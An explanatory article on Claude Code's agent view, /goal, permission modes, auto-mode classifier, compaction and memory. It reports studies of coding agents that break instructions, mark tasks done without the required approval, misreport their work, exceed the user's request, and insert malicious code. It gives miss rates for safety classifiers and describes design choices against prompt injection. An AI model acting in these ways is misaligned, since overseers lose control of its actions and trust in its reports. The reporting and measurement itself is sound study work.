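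Some jobs can't be separated this way, such as when each module relies on data types defined in the previous one. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents for work with many dependencies, and a single session with `/goal` is probably the safest option here. An agent team fits the narrower case where modules have separate files but decisions about one affect the others. For example, one teammate might name a new payment error and tell the others to use that name. The lead has to divide the files carefully because Claude Code doesn't give teammates separate worktrees.

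Projects would be the natural choice if the 40 modules were spread over several repositories. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude retires an outdated interface across a company's server, web and mobile code. It starts a thread for each repository, then lists which pull requests have to merge first. The developer would need access to the beta and would have to run the work in the cloud.

### What was new in May 2026

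Most of the ideas behind both features already existed. The Ralph loop had kept agents working after a turn ended since the summer of 2025, and Codex had made the technique a command, also named `/goal`. Developers ran parallel sessions in tabs and tmux, and other products already listed agents on one screen. Claude Code had offered subagents since July 2025 and agent teams since February 2026.

The separate evaluator has the strongest claim to being new. Vaughan calls it "genuinely novel", which is fair compared with Codex's `/goal` or the Ralph plugin but otherwise too generous, because Anthropic had launched Outcomes, which has a separate grader, five days earlier. On May 11, Anthropic added a way to get a second model's judgment inside an ordinary coding session by typing one sentence.

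Agent view was new mainly because it was built into Claude Code. Developers could already assemble something similar from tmux, worktrees and a third-party session list, but Anthropic could connect its list directly to the program that runs the sessions.

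## Leaving sessions unattended: permissions, attention and cost

A developer who starts three tasks in agent view and then turns to other work is supervising by exception, acting only when a session needs a response or finishes. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) puts "management by exception" at the top of a six-level scale. At that level, a manager agent assigns the work, checks the results and passes on only the decisions that need a person, whereas in agent view the developer does those jobs.

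Leaving sessions unattended saves attention only if they stop when they should, their summaries are accurate, and the developer has time to review the results. Problems with any of these are hard to notice from the list, where a session that should have asked a question but didn't looks the same as one that didn't need to.

### Sessions that should have asked

There is some evidence that Claude stops more often on harder tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

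A developer who waits for Claude to ask for input can miss problems that users in the same study caught by interrupting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users apparently kept watching even when they stopped approving each step. They let Claude run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20%, but they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

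Agents also continue when the developer has told them to wait. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents broke an instruction in 38% of the breakdowns that developers complained about, and in 49% of those in command-line sessions. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval they had been told to get. Developers had to correct the agent explicitly in 91% of the cases where the record showed that a problem was resolved.

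However, about 90% of the breakdowns wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. If Claude spends an hour on the wrong login fix in its own worktree, the developer can discard the branch. The risk is greater when a command affects something outside the repository, such as a shared database.

Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, and `/goal` can send it back to work after it has asked one. Claude still asks in auto mode if the prompt explicitly tells it to, so a developer who cares about the password format can write "ask me before choosing a format" in the task.

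### `/goal` grants no permissions

Since `/goal` removes only the prompts between turns and auto mode only the approvals within them, unattended work usually needs both:

| | Manual mode | Auto mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No goal | Claude stops for approvals and at the end of each turn | Claude stops at the end of each turn |
| Active goal | Claude stops for approvals | Claude can work until a verdict, an error or repeated blocks end the run |

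A session given a goal in Manual mode may stop at its first test command and wait until the developer returns to approve it. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode for goals that run unattended.

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six modes:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking |
| :--- | :--- |
| Plan | Explore the code and propose changes, but not edit the source |
| Manual | Read files in the project and run read-only commands |
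| `acceptEdits` | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
| Auto | Take actions that pass the automatic checks |
| `dontAsk` | Take actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance (Claude Code refuses the rest without asking) |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything |

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to the separate reviewing model, called the classifier. For the login fix, Claude could edit the password code freely, but the classifier would check most shell commands. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, force-pushes and merging a pull request that no person has approved.

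When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a session started with `-p`, there may be nobody to ask, so the action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

The classifier and the evaluator behind `/goal` receive different parts of the session. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the actions Claude tries to take, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the output because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. The evaluator has neither protection, since it receives Claude's explanations as well as the output, which it needs to judge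 whether the tests passed.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in the conversation, such as "don't push", but compaction can remove the message that contains the limit. A deny rule in the settings is safer for an overnight job because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

### The mode a background session starts in

When a developer moves a conversation to the background with `/bg`, it keeps its permission mode. A session started with `claude --bg`, or from an agent view opened in the shell, begins in the same mode as a new session in that folder. In version 2.1.283 and later, the built-in default for terminal sessions is auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health data. Developers can choose another mode for all sessions they start from agent view by opening it with a flag, as in `claude agents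 --permission-mode plan`.

The rules are stricter when the developer opens agent view by pressing the left arrow key in an existing session. The project's settings then can't give a new session a more permissive mode than the existing one has. If a developer in plan mode starts a task in a folder whose settings specify `acceptEdits`, the new session starts in plan mode. The developer's personal settings can still set it to `acceptEdits`.

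A project's settings cannot select auto mode or `bypassPermissions`. This is probably because these settings often come with the repository, so anyone who can change the repository could otherwise give Claude more freedom on other people's machines.

When a project's settings request auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request and uses its built-in default, which is now usually auto mode, instead of the developer's personal setting. Read literally, the documentation implies that a developer who chose Manual mode could still start in auto mode in such a project. Starting Claude Code with `--permission-mode manual` prevents this because the flag overrides all settings files.

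To bypass permissions, the developer has to enable the mode at launch and accept a warning about actions taken without checks. That acceptance applies to a background session only if it is recorded in the user's own settings or in those managed by an organization. If no acceptance is recorded anywhere, `claude --bg` won't start the session. If it is recorded only in the project's local settings, the session starts in Manual mode. Administrators can disable the mode, and on macOS and Linux the root user can't use it outside a recognized sandbox.

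Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. Even there, Claude Code asks before running a command that it recognizes as deleting the home folder, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

### How often auto mode's checks fail

Auto mode became generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the first error rates in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later ones in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* from besthub.dev summarizes a separate stress test with much worse results.

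| Test | Sample | Dangerous actions missed |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Two sets of attacks | 7% |
| Stress test summarized by besthub.dev | 142 | 81% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to unattended work because it comes from actions Claude attempted in real sessions. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to force-push.

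The same tests show how much safety Anthropic gave up to reduce interruptions. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. A slower second check reviewed everything the first one blocked, which reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At that 0.4% rate, it would take about 5,000 actions for false blocks alone to reach the limit of 20.

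In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

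The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users miss. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

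Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Auto mode added little protection in a test of hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content. On average, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, and none succeeded against three Claude models with it.

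The stress test used vague requests in 128 scenarios. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because edits in the project folder skip it, but the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it checked. The test used Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and the scenarios were designed to be difficult, so 81% is not a normal miss rate. The result does suggest that auto mode is much weaker when the user's request is vague.

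Auto mode is clearly an improvement for developers who would otherwise bypass permissions or click "yes" without reading. Anthropic says it is arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. But careful review isn't really an option for an unattended session, because the session would wait until someone came back. It is more useful to compare auto mode with a narrow list of approved commands in `dontAsk` mode, which is less flexible but also never waits.

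### Summaries in place of evidence

Agent view's rows are only as accurate as the sessions' own reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that agents reported their own work inaccurately in 23% of breakdowns overall and 27% of those in command-line sessions. Breakdowns became less common over the study period, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

A wrong summary does little harm unless the developer reads it instead of the code changes and test results. Osmani calls this "summary substitution" and recommends that each result come with the code changes, test output, logs and known gaps.

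Some developers already work from summaries. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. One kept track of sessions by reading text files the agents had written and said, "I'm not looking at code."

### How many sessions one person can handle

Research on people controlling several robots offers a simple way to estimate how many sessions a person can supervise. The estimate is called fan-out:

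**fan-out = time a machine works unaided ÷ time each intervention takes + 1**

If each session works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the developer's time, the limit is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 sessions. The other five can work while the developer helps one. Helping all six takes 24 minutes, and by then the first needs help again, so the developer has no time left for anything else.

Reviewing the results lowers the limit. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code per minute, while agents write 140 to 200. The following table assumes 30 lines per minute and adds the review to the 4 minutes for each intervention:

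| Lines to review | Review time | Total per intervention | Maximum number of sessions |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 0 min | 4 min | 6.0 |
| 180 | 6 min | 10 min | 3.0 |
| 300 | 10 min | 14 min | 2.4 |
| 480 | 16 min | 20 min | 2.0 |

Some interventions don't include a review. If Claude asks two short questions in each session for every 300-line result, the average intervention takes a little over 7 minutes and the limit is 3.7 sessions.

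Even these limits are optimistic because they assume that two sessions never need help at the same time. If the working and intervention times vary randomly around 20 and 4 minutes, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of almost 6 minutes with six sessions. With three sessions, the average wait is about a minute and a half, and the developer is busy only about half the time. The formula also leaves out the time the developer needs to remember what each session was doing.

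Twenty minutes of unaided work was unusual in early 2026, when the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. If each turn lasted that long and each reply took a minute, the limit would be 1.75 sessions, so even a second session would sometimes have to wait. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

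Those figures predate `/goal`, which can join many turns into one long stretch of work. This raises the limit if interventions stay the same length, but the developer may also have a larger change to review. If a goal doubles both the unaided time, from 20 to 40 minutes, and the intervention, from 10 to 20 minutes, the limit stays at three.

### What happens when developers run agents in parallel

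The developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran about as many sessions as the formula suggests. Eight of the 14 typically ran three at once. In their usual setups, their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also delegated small, isolated tasks to 20 cloud sessions. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions and 49% running one. All 14 worked in the same research organization and were experienced users, so these figures don't represent developers in general.

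They mostly started extra sessions to fill the time they would have spent waiting, but all 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One described constantly answering questions and redirecting agents while running five or six. Another had forgotten what they asked the first session to do by the time they returned to it. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were also the signals people missed most often.

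The researchers then tested whether ParallelPilot, a screen similar to agent view, would help. It lists sessions by status and highlights those that need attention. It also plans the work, warns about tasks that change the same file and keeps a record of each session. Sixteen participants spent 20 minutes on one set of six coding tasks with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on another set without it.

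| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Average tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 | 14 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |

The 63% increase in speed is good evidence that developers benefit from support for parallel work, but it doesn't measure the gain from agent view, which doesn't plan the work or warn about overlapping tasks. The study also left out code review and merging, the steps that most limit the number of sessions according to the fan-out estimate, so the gain in everyday work could be much smaller.

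Participants reported that tracking the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. A status screen can quickly show that a session needs help, but the developer still has to understand the code to give useful instructions.

Even people who have time to review an AI's work may not do it carefully. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how closely they checked AI work depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. One became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

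Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even with an explicit warning, 56% accepted it. The agent was deliberately harmful, which is unusual, but ordinary mistakes can also pass a superficial review.

One reply is that automatic tests can do much of the checking. Osmani argues that an agent can be given more autonomy on a payment system change that has strong tests and is easy to undo than on a documentation task with no reliable check. Tests reduce the time needed to review each result, so one person can supervise more sessions. Without them, finished sessions pile up in a review queue. Osmani lists long queues and alert fatigue as typical failures of management by exception.

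It is therefore safest to add sessions only while reviews keep up. If three pull requests are already waiting, a fourth session lengthens the queue before it produces any finished work. The developer could instead review the login fix, or give Claude a task that needs only a short answer, such as finding the cause of the flaky test.

### Ten sessions draw on one quota

Each background session uses the developer's subscription allowance just as an ordinary session does. According to Anthropic, running ten sessions in parallel uses the allowance roughly ten times as fast as running one.

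The XDA task described earlier used 46,000 tokens in about 25 minutes. Ten similar tasks would use about 460,000 tokens whether they ran in parallel or one after another, but in parallel they would finish in about 25 minutes instead of a little over four hours. Running sessions in parallel doesn't by itself make the work more expensive, but the developer reaches a usage limit sooner.

Each new session can add to the cost, though, because it may have to read the same parts of the codebase again. Two overlapping fixes may require a third round of work to combine them, and an unattended session that follows a wrong approach can use many tokens before the developer notices.

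Developers can estimate how long their allowance will last by running one typical session and checking how much it uses. If the session uses 8% in an hour, the full allowance covers about 12.5 hours of session time. That is enough to run one session all day, five for two and a half hours, or ten for an hour and a quarter. With ten sessions, the allowance could limit the developer more than their attention does.

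The higher usage limits from the May 2026 conference let the same number of sessions run longer, or more sessions run for the same time. They don't change the arithmetic, and the current documentation still gives the tenfold figure.

The supporting models add smaller costs. Anthropic says the `/goal` evaluator's cost is typically negligible compared with that of Claude's main work. Since August 7, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for auto mode's classifier. On Enterprise plans and accounts billed through the API, separate classifier requests still count toward usage. When Anthropic's server performs the checks as part of Claude's main requests, there are no separate requests to count.

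Because the sessions share an allowance, they can all reach the limit at once. If this happens to ten sessions at 2 a.m., the developer may find ten half-finished branches in the morning instead of a few completed ones. When there is no hurry, running two or three sessions at a time makes it more likely that some of the work is ready to review before the limit stops the rest.

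## What "infinite" context meant

A session that runs overnight produces far more text than one in which a person types every message, and Claude can use only as much of that text as its context window holds. On May 9, two days before Anthropic released agent view and `/goal`, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude with “infinite” context windows and multi-agent AI workflows* (2026) suggested that this limit was gone. It reported a set of upgrades to Claude, including "what it describes as infinite context windows".

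Anthropic had not released "infinite" context. The phrase came from a conference remark about future models, which people retold twice over three days, dropping its qualifications.

### From "feel infinite" to "infinite"

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research, made the remark in the opening keynote in San Francisco on May 6. In his live notes, Willison quoted the words "Context windows that feel infinite" and added that this was in combination with high-quality memory. Penn mentioned it between better judgment about code and coordination among several agents. A few minutes earlier, Anthropic had told the audience there would be no new model that day. Two minutes after the remark, Willison wrote that the SpaceX computing deal was practically the only news so far.

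Penn was almost certainly describing a product direction. The keynote notes on jc-aiwiki, made from a machine transcript, list the three items as "product-direction commitments". Penn then advised developers to design for the next model.

Anthropic gave much the same presentation in London two weeks later. In sozai.app's automatic transcript, *Code with Claude London 2026*, one of Penn's colleagues introduces the list with "here's what to look forward to from here", then speaks of context windows that "feel effectively infinite" as models work for longer "without losing their core intent". Penn may have introduced the list differently in San Francisco, but neither account of that keynote describes a larger window that developers could use.

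The first retelling appeared on the day of the San Francisco keynote, in a YouTube video titled *Claude's New "Infinite" Context Window Model, Doubled Rate Limits, Multi-Agent Cordination*. The narrator says Anthropic "hinted" at an infinite context window for its next generation of models. This leaves out "feel" and the condition about memory but still places the window in the future, while the video's title reads like the announcement of a finished model.

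Tech Newsday then described the upgrades as already available, writing that Anthropic "has introduced" them and that Claude can "now" retain substantially more information. It credited the YouTube channel World of AI and Anthropic's own "roadmap discussions", but a roadmap normally lists what a company has not yet released.

The YouTube video is probably the World of AI source. The video and the article both describe Outcomes as iterative self-correction and give the same figures for the SpaceX deal. The article also mentions a future "Cloud 5", the same speech-recognition error for "Claude 5" that appears in the video's transcript. If the writer worked from that transcript, they started without the original wording.

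The article makes a similar error in saying that all paid plans now have doubled API limits. According to Anthropic's recap, the company doubled the limits on Claude Code and separately raised the API limits for Claude Opus.

The recap is also the best evidence of what Anthropic did announce. Apart from the higher limits, it lists four additions to Managed Agents:

- dreaming, which reviews past sessions and improves the agents' stored notes
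- multiagent orchestration, in which a lead agent delegates work to specialists
- Outcomes, with its separate grader
- webhooks, which notify the developer when an agent has finished

None of these enlarges a context window. Two of them help Claude deal with more material than one window holds, which may be why the claim seemed plausible. Each specialist agent has its own window, and dreaming carries lessons from one session to the next. The *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.139* release notes don't list a larger window either.

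### A larger window holds more of the original text

A language model has no memory of earlier turns. It rereads the whole conversation each time, as Batitskaia (2026) explains in *A model remembers nothing*. Developers who use a model through its API can write its earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue as if it had written them. Anything that looks like memory in Claude Code therefore depends on the text the program puts into the context window.

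With a larger window, Claude Code can send more of that text in its original form. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, these models support a window of 1 million tokens:

- the Fable models
- Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 5 and later
- Opus 4.6 and later
- Haiku 5.5

Availability depends on the user's plan. In May, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrated a session with a window of 200,000 tokens. A typical source file in that illustration takes up 2,400 tokens, so the smaller window would hold about 80 files and the larger one about 400.

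A full window is expensive because every request includes what came before it. If each request adds 5,000 tokens, the hundredth contains 500,000 tokens, and all hundred together contain about 25 million. Batitskaia noticed in daily work with Claude Code that long sessions cost much more than short ones, even though the questions at the end were just as short. Caching lowers the price of recently processed text, but with a truly infinite window, the cost of a single question would still have no upper limit.

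### Compaction keeps a summary

Compaction lets a session continue when the conversation no longer fits. In Claude Code, it works like this:

1. The conversation approaches the limit, and Claude Code starts compaction automatically. A developer can also start it earlier by typing `/compact`.
2. A model writes a structured summary. It covers the user's requests, the main technical ideas, the files involved, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and the work still to do.
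3. Claude Code replaces the conversation in the window with the summary. The full output of commands and Claude's intermediate reasoning are no longer there.
4. Claude Code reloads the project's standing instructions and Claude's saved notes from disk.
5. Claude Code rereads up to five files that Claude read or edited in the session, choosing those modified most recently.

In Anthropic's illustration, about 14,400 tokens of conversation shrink to a summary of about 1,700, though the ratio is only an example. Claude still has a record of reading the login code and of what it changed there, but it may not have the exact lines.

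What remains depends on how each piece of text entered the window:

| Text | After compaction |
| :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code's built-in instructions | Unchanged |
| `CLAUDE.md` in the project's main folder, general rules, and Claude's saved notes | Reloaded in full from disk, up to the usual size limit for the notes |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder, and rules for particular files | Absent until Claude reads a matching file again |
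| Skills in use (instructions for particular kinds of task) | Reloaded up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, with the oldest dropped first |
| The five files that Claude Code rereads | Full text up to 5,000 tokens, otherwise only the file's location |
| Messages and command output | Only what the summary includes |

Claude Code compacts a very long session several times, and each new summary has to cover the previous one as well as the newer work. If a minor detail hypothetically had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving five. This is why an instruction from Monday morning is more likely to be lost than one from an hour ago, even if each summary is good.

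Compaction works the same way in the million-token window but happens later. Developers can also compact before reaching the limit. `/autocompact 500k` makes Claude Code compact the conversation at 500,000 tokens, and `/compact focus on the auth bug fix` lets them specify what the summary should focus on. With `/rewind`, they can summarize only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message.

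Earlier compaction also saves tokens, but it loses detail. In the example with 5,000 new tokens per request, compacting at 100,000 tokens down to 12,000 would reduce the total for a hundred requests from about 25 million to about 5.5 million, plus the tokens used to write the summaries.

### Memory files and saved conversations

Memory files carry information into sessions that don't include the original conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds. `CLAUDE.md` contains lasting instructions from the user, such as the project's coding rules. Auto memory contains what Claude has learned while working, such as the project's build command or a mistake to avoid.

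Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` and auto memory before the developer types anything. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory, whichever comes first. That is roughly 6,000 tokens of English text, or 0.6% of the largest context window, which is enough for useful reminders but not for a record of the project's history. A subagent usually loads `CLAUDE.md` but doesn't receive the main session's auto memory.

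Anthropic also uses the word "memory" for a feature of its chat app. In August 2026, it extended the feature to Cowork, its agent for general office work. The feature lets users edit or delete what Claude remembers, and it is separate from the files in a code project.

Resuming a saved conversation restores one earlier session, but the context window is no larger, and the restored text takes up space in it again. A new session starts with a nearly empty window, and only the memory files connect it to earlier work.

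### One rule and one error log

Suppose the website's developer asks Claude to investigate the login failures and adds, "leave the payment code alone". Claude prints a 30,000-token error log and finds the cause in one line about an old password format. The session continues for hours, and Claude Code compacts the conversation. The next day, the developer starts a new session.

| | After compaction | In a new session |
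| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The rule, stated only in conversation | Present if the summary includes it | Absent, unless Claude saved it in its notes |
| The same rule in the main `CLAUDE.md` | Present word for word | Present word for word |
| The error log | The cause is probably in the summary, but most of the log is gone | Absent, though Claude can reopen the log if it is still on disk |

A rule given in the conversation survives compaction only if the model that writes the summary includes it. In version 2.1.139, the same update that introduced agent view and `/goal`, Anthropic changed the compaction prompt so that it "asks the model to preserve sensitive user instructions". This should help with a rule like the one about payment code. But the release notes don't define "sensitive", and an ordinary preference, such as British spelling on the login page, might not qualify. The model may also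 fail to follow the prompt, so even the payment rule can still get lost.

Putting the rule in the main `CLAUDE.md` avoids this problem because Claude Code copies the text from disk instead of summarizing it. Claude may still disobey the rule, so the developer needs a deny rule or a hook to enforce it.

A rule in `payments/CLAUDE.md` leaves Claude's context at compaction and returns when Claude next reads a file in that folder. This is usually soon enough for a rule about editing payment code, since Claude normally reads a file before changing it. That file would be a poor place for a rule about the whole website, because Claude could work in other folders without reloading it.

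Compaction is meant to discard most of the log. Claude needs the line about the password format, not the thousands of lines about successful logins. However, nobody knows in advance which lines will matter. If a payment error turns up the next day, the same log might contain its first occurrence, but there would have been no reason to include it in the summary.

If a subagent had read the log instead, the main session would have only the subagent's account of it. In Anthropic's illustration, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result.

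In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, Leth (2026) describes banning a word from the interface of a food journal app because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver. Claude Code removed the word everywhere, but Leth forgot to write the rule down. A few weeks later, the word reappeared in new text from a session that had no information about the ban.

Compaction did not cause this loss, but it would have the same effect if the summary left out a rule, because Claude can't follow a rule that isn't in its context window. Leth points out that such mistakes are hard to notice, because a model that has never received a decision still produces reasonable-looking work. If the model argued against the decision, the user could correct it at once. After every session, Leth now has Claude write down what happened.

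### Dreaming rewrites the notes

Notes like these can be wrong, go out of date or pile up. Dreaming is Anthropic's method for maintaining them. Its launch post describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memory, extracts patterns and curates the memory. The agent's next session then starts with the revised notes.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), compaction works on one conversation with one agent, while dreaming can compare many sessions by several agents. Dreaming can therefore find a recurring mistake, or a preference that a whole team shares, even if each session contains only one instance.

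The keynote demonstration used an invented company that lands drones on the moon. The process ran overnight and wrote a file called `descent-playbook.md` with lessons from earlier missions. According to jc-aiwiki, the drones then did better at two landing sites where they had failed before. This staged demonstration illustrates the procedure but is little evidence of the typical benefit.

Anthropic announced dreaming for Managed Agents, not for Claude Code. Anthropic's conference program, *Code with Claude San Francisco*, lists a talk by Mahesh Murag on memory and dreaming, and the description also mentions only Managed Agents. Access to dreaming in Managed Agents was limited at first. The recap says the new features were available to all developers, but the launch post calls dreaming a research preview, and Willison found that developers had to request access.

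Anthropic returned to the subject in November with *The components of agent memory* (2026). 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's definition of agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes compaction and anything Claude learns within a single conversation. Anthropic thus separates what the May news story had combined under "infinite context".

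### How well notes replace the full record

The November article includes several experiments on whether notes help. In one, different Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* and decided what to write down. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. It recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately, and later spent much of its effort searching the files. Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game.

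The newer models are better at almost everything, so the experiment doesn't prove that fewer files caused the better results. It does show that a large store of notes is no advantage if the model can't find what it needs. Models also benefited less from memory when told to record only failures than when they chose what to record.

A wrong note can be worse than none. In one game, Claude recorded a building's position incorrectly, relied on the note and kept falling into the same trap. Dreaming corrected the note by comparing it with the original session record, and Claude then got past that part of the game. A summary or note can be checked this way only if the full record still exists.

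Notes can also become wrong when the facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent added new notes without revising old ones. After the facts changed, it scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. In a code project, the note "passwords use the old format" causes the same problem once the passwords have been migrated to a new format. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

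Organized notes can improve on search when the material is much too large for a context window. 杨 describes a test collection of 350,000 company documents with about 420 million tokens, enough to fill the largest Claude window 420 times. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports that, on 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with both a search tool and a wiki built from the documents, and 53% with search alone.

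An eight-point gain is worthwhile, but the test had only 25 questions, so a few could account for most of the gain. Even the better method missed 39% of the criteria. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki had no clear benefit, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. A developer with a small, well-organized repository may likewise gain little from elaborate notes, because Claude can search the code directly.

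Loading more notes at the start isn't a solution either. According to 杨, too much preloaded memory uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions. Anthropic similarly says that old conversation crowds out the files Claude needs next, and recommends `/clear` between unrelated tasks.

A large enough window also doesn't guarantee that the model will use the space. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped files that would have fit easily, and a larger window would not have changed that.

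None of these experiments compares a compacted Claude Code session with the same session in full. They support keeping notes short, verified and up to date, but they don't measure how much accuracy a coding session loses each time Claude Code summarizes it.

### When a finite window can feel infinite

The London wording suggests that a reasonable test for Penn's phrase is whether a model can keep working without losing its "core intent". By that standard, a fixed-size window could feel infinite. Suppose Claude migrates the website's 40 modules one at a time. For module 31, it needs the migration rules, the current code, a list of finished modules and perhaps a few lessons from earlier failures. If the rules are in `CLAUDE.md`, the code and the list are on disk, and the summary includes the lessons, Claude doesn't need the full conversation about module 3, and the developer might never notice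 that it is gone.

Many programming tasks have this form, because the code records most of the results. Automatic compaction also normally lets a session continue after the window fills, without any action from the developer. For such work, "feels infinite" fairly describes Anthropic's aim, and Claude Code already comes close when the project's files are in good order.

Taken literally, the claim is false. Each request to Claude can contain at most 1 million tokens, and the rest has to be summarized, left on disk or dropped. Sometimes even compaction can't make a conversation fit, which is one of the errors that clear an active goal.

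The difference becomes noticeable when an important fact existed only in the conversation, such as the reason for rejecting a design, a warning about the payment code, or a line in the error log that nobody thought important at the time. With a larger window, Claude Code removes such details later, and a better summary preserves more of them. A developer can do more by writing the rules that must not get lost into the project's main `CLAUDE.md` before leaving a session to run overnight.
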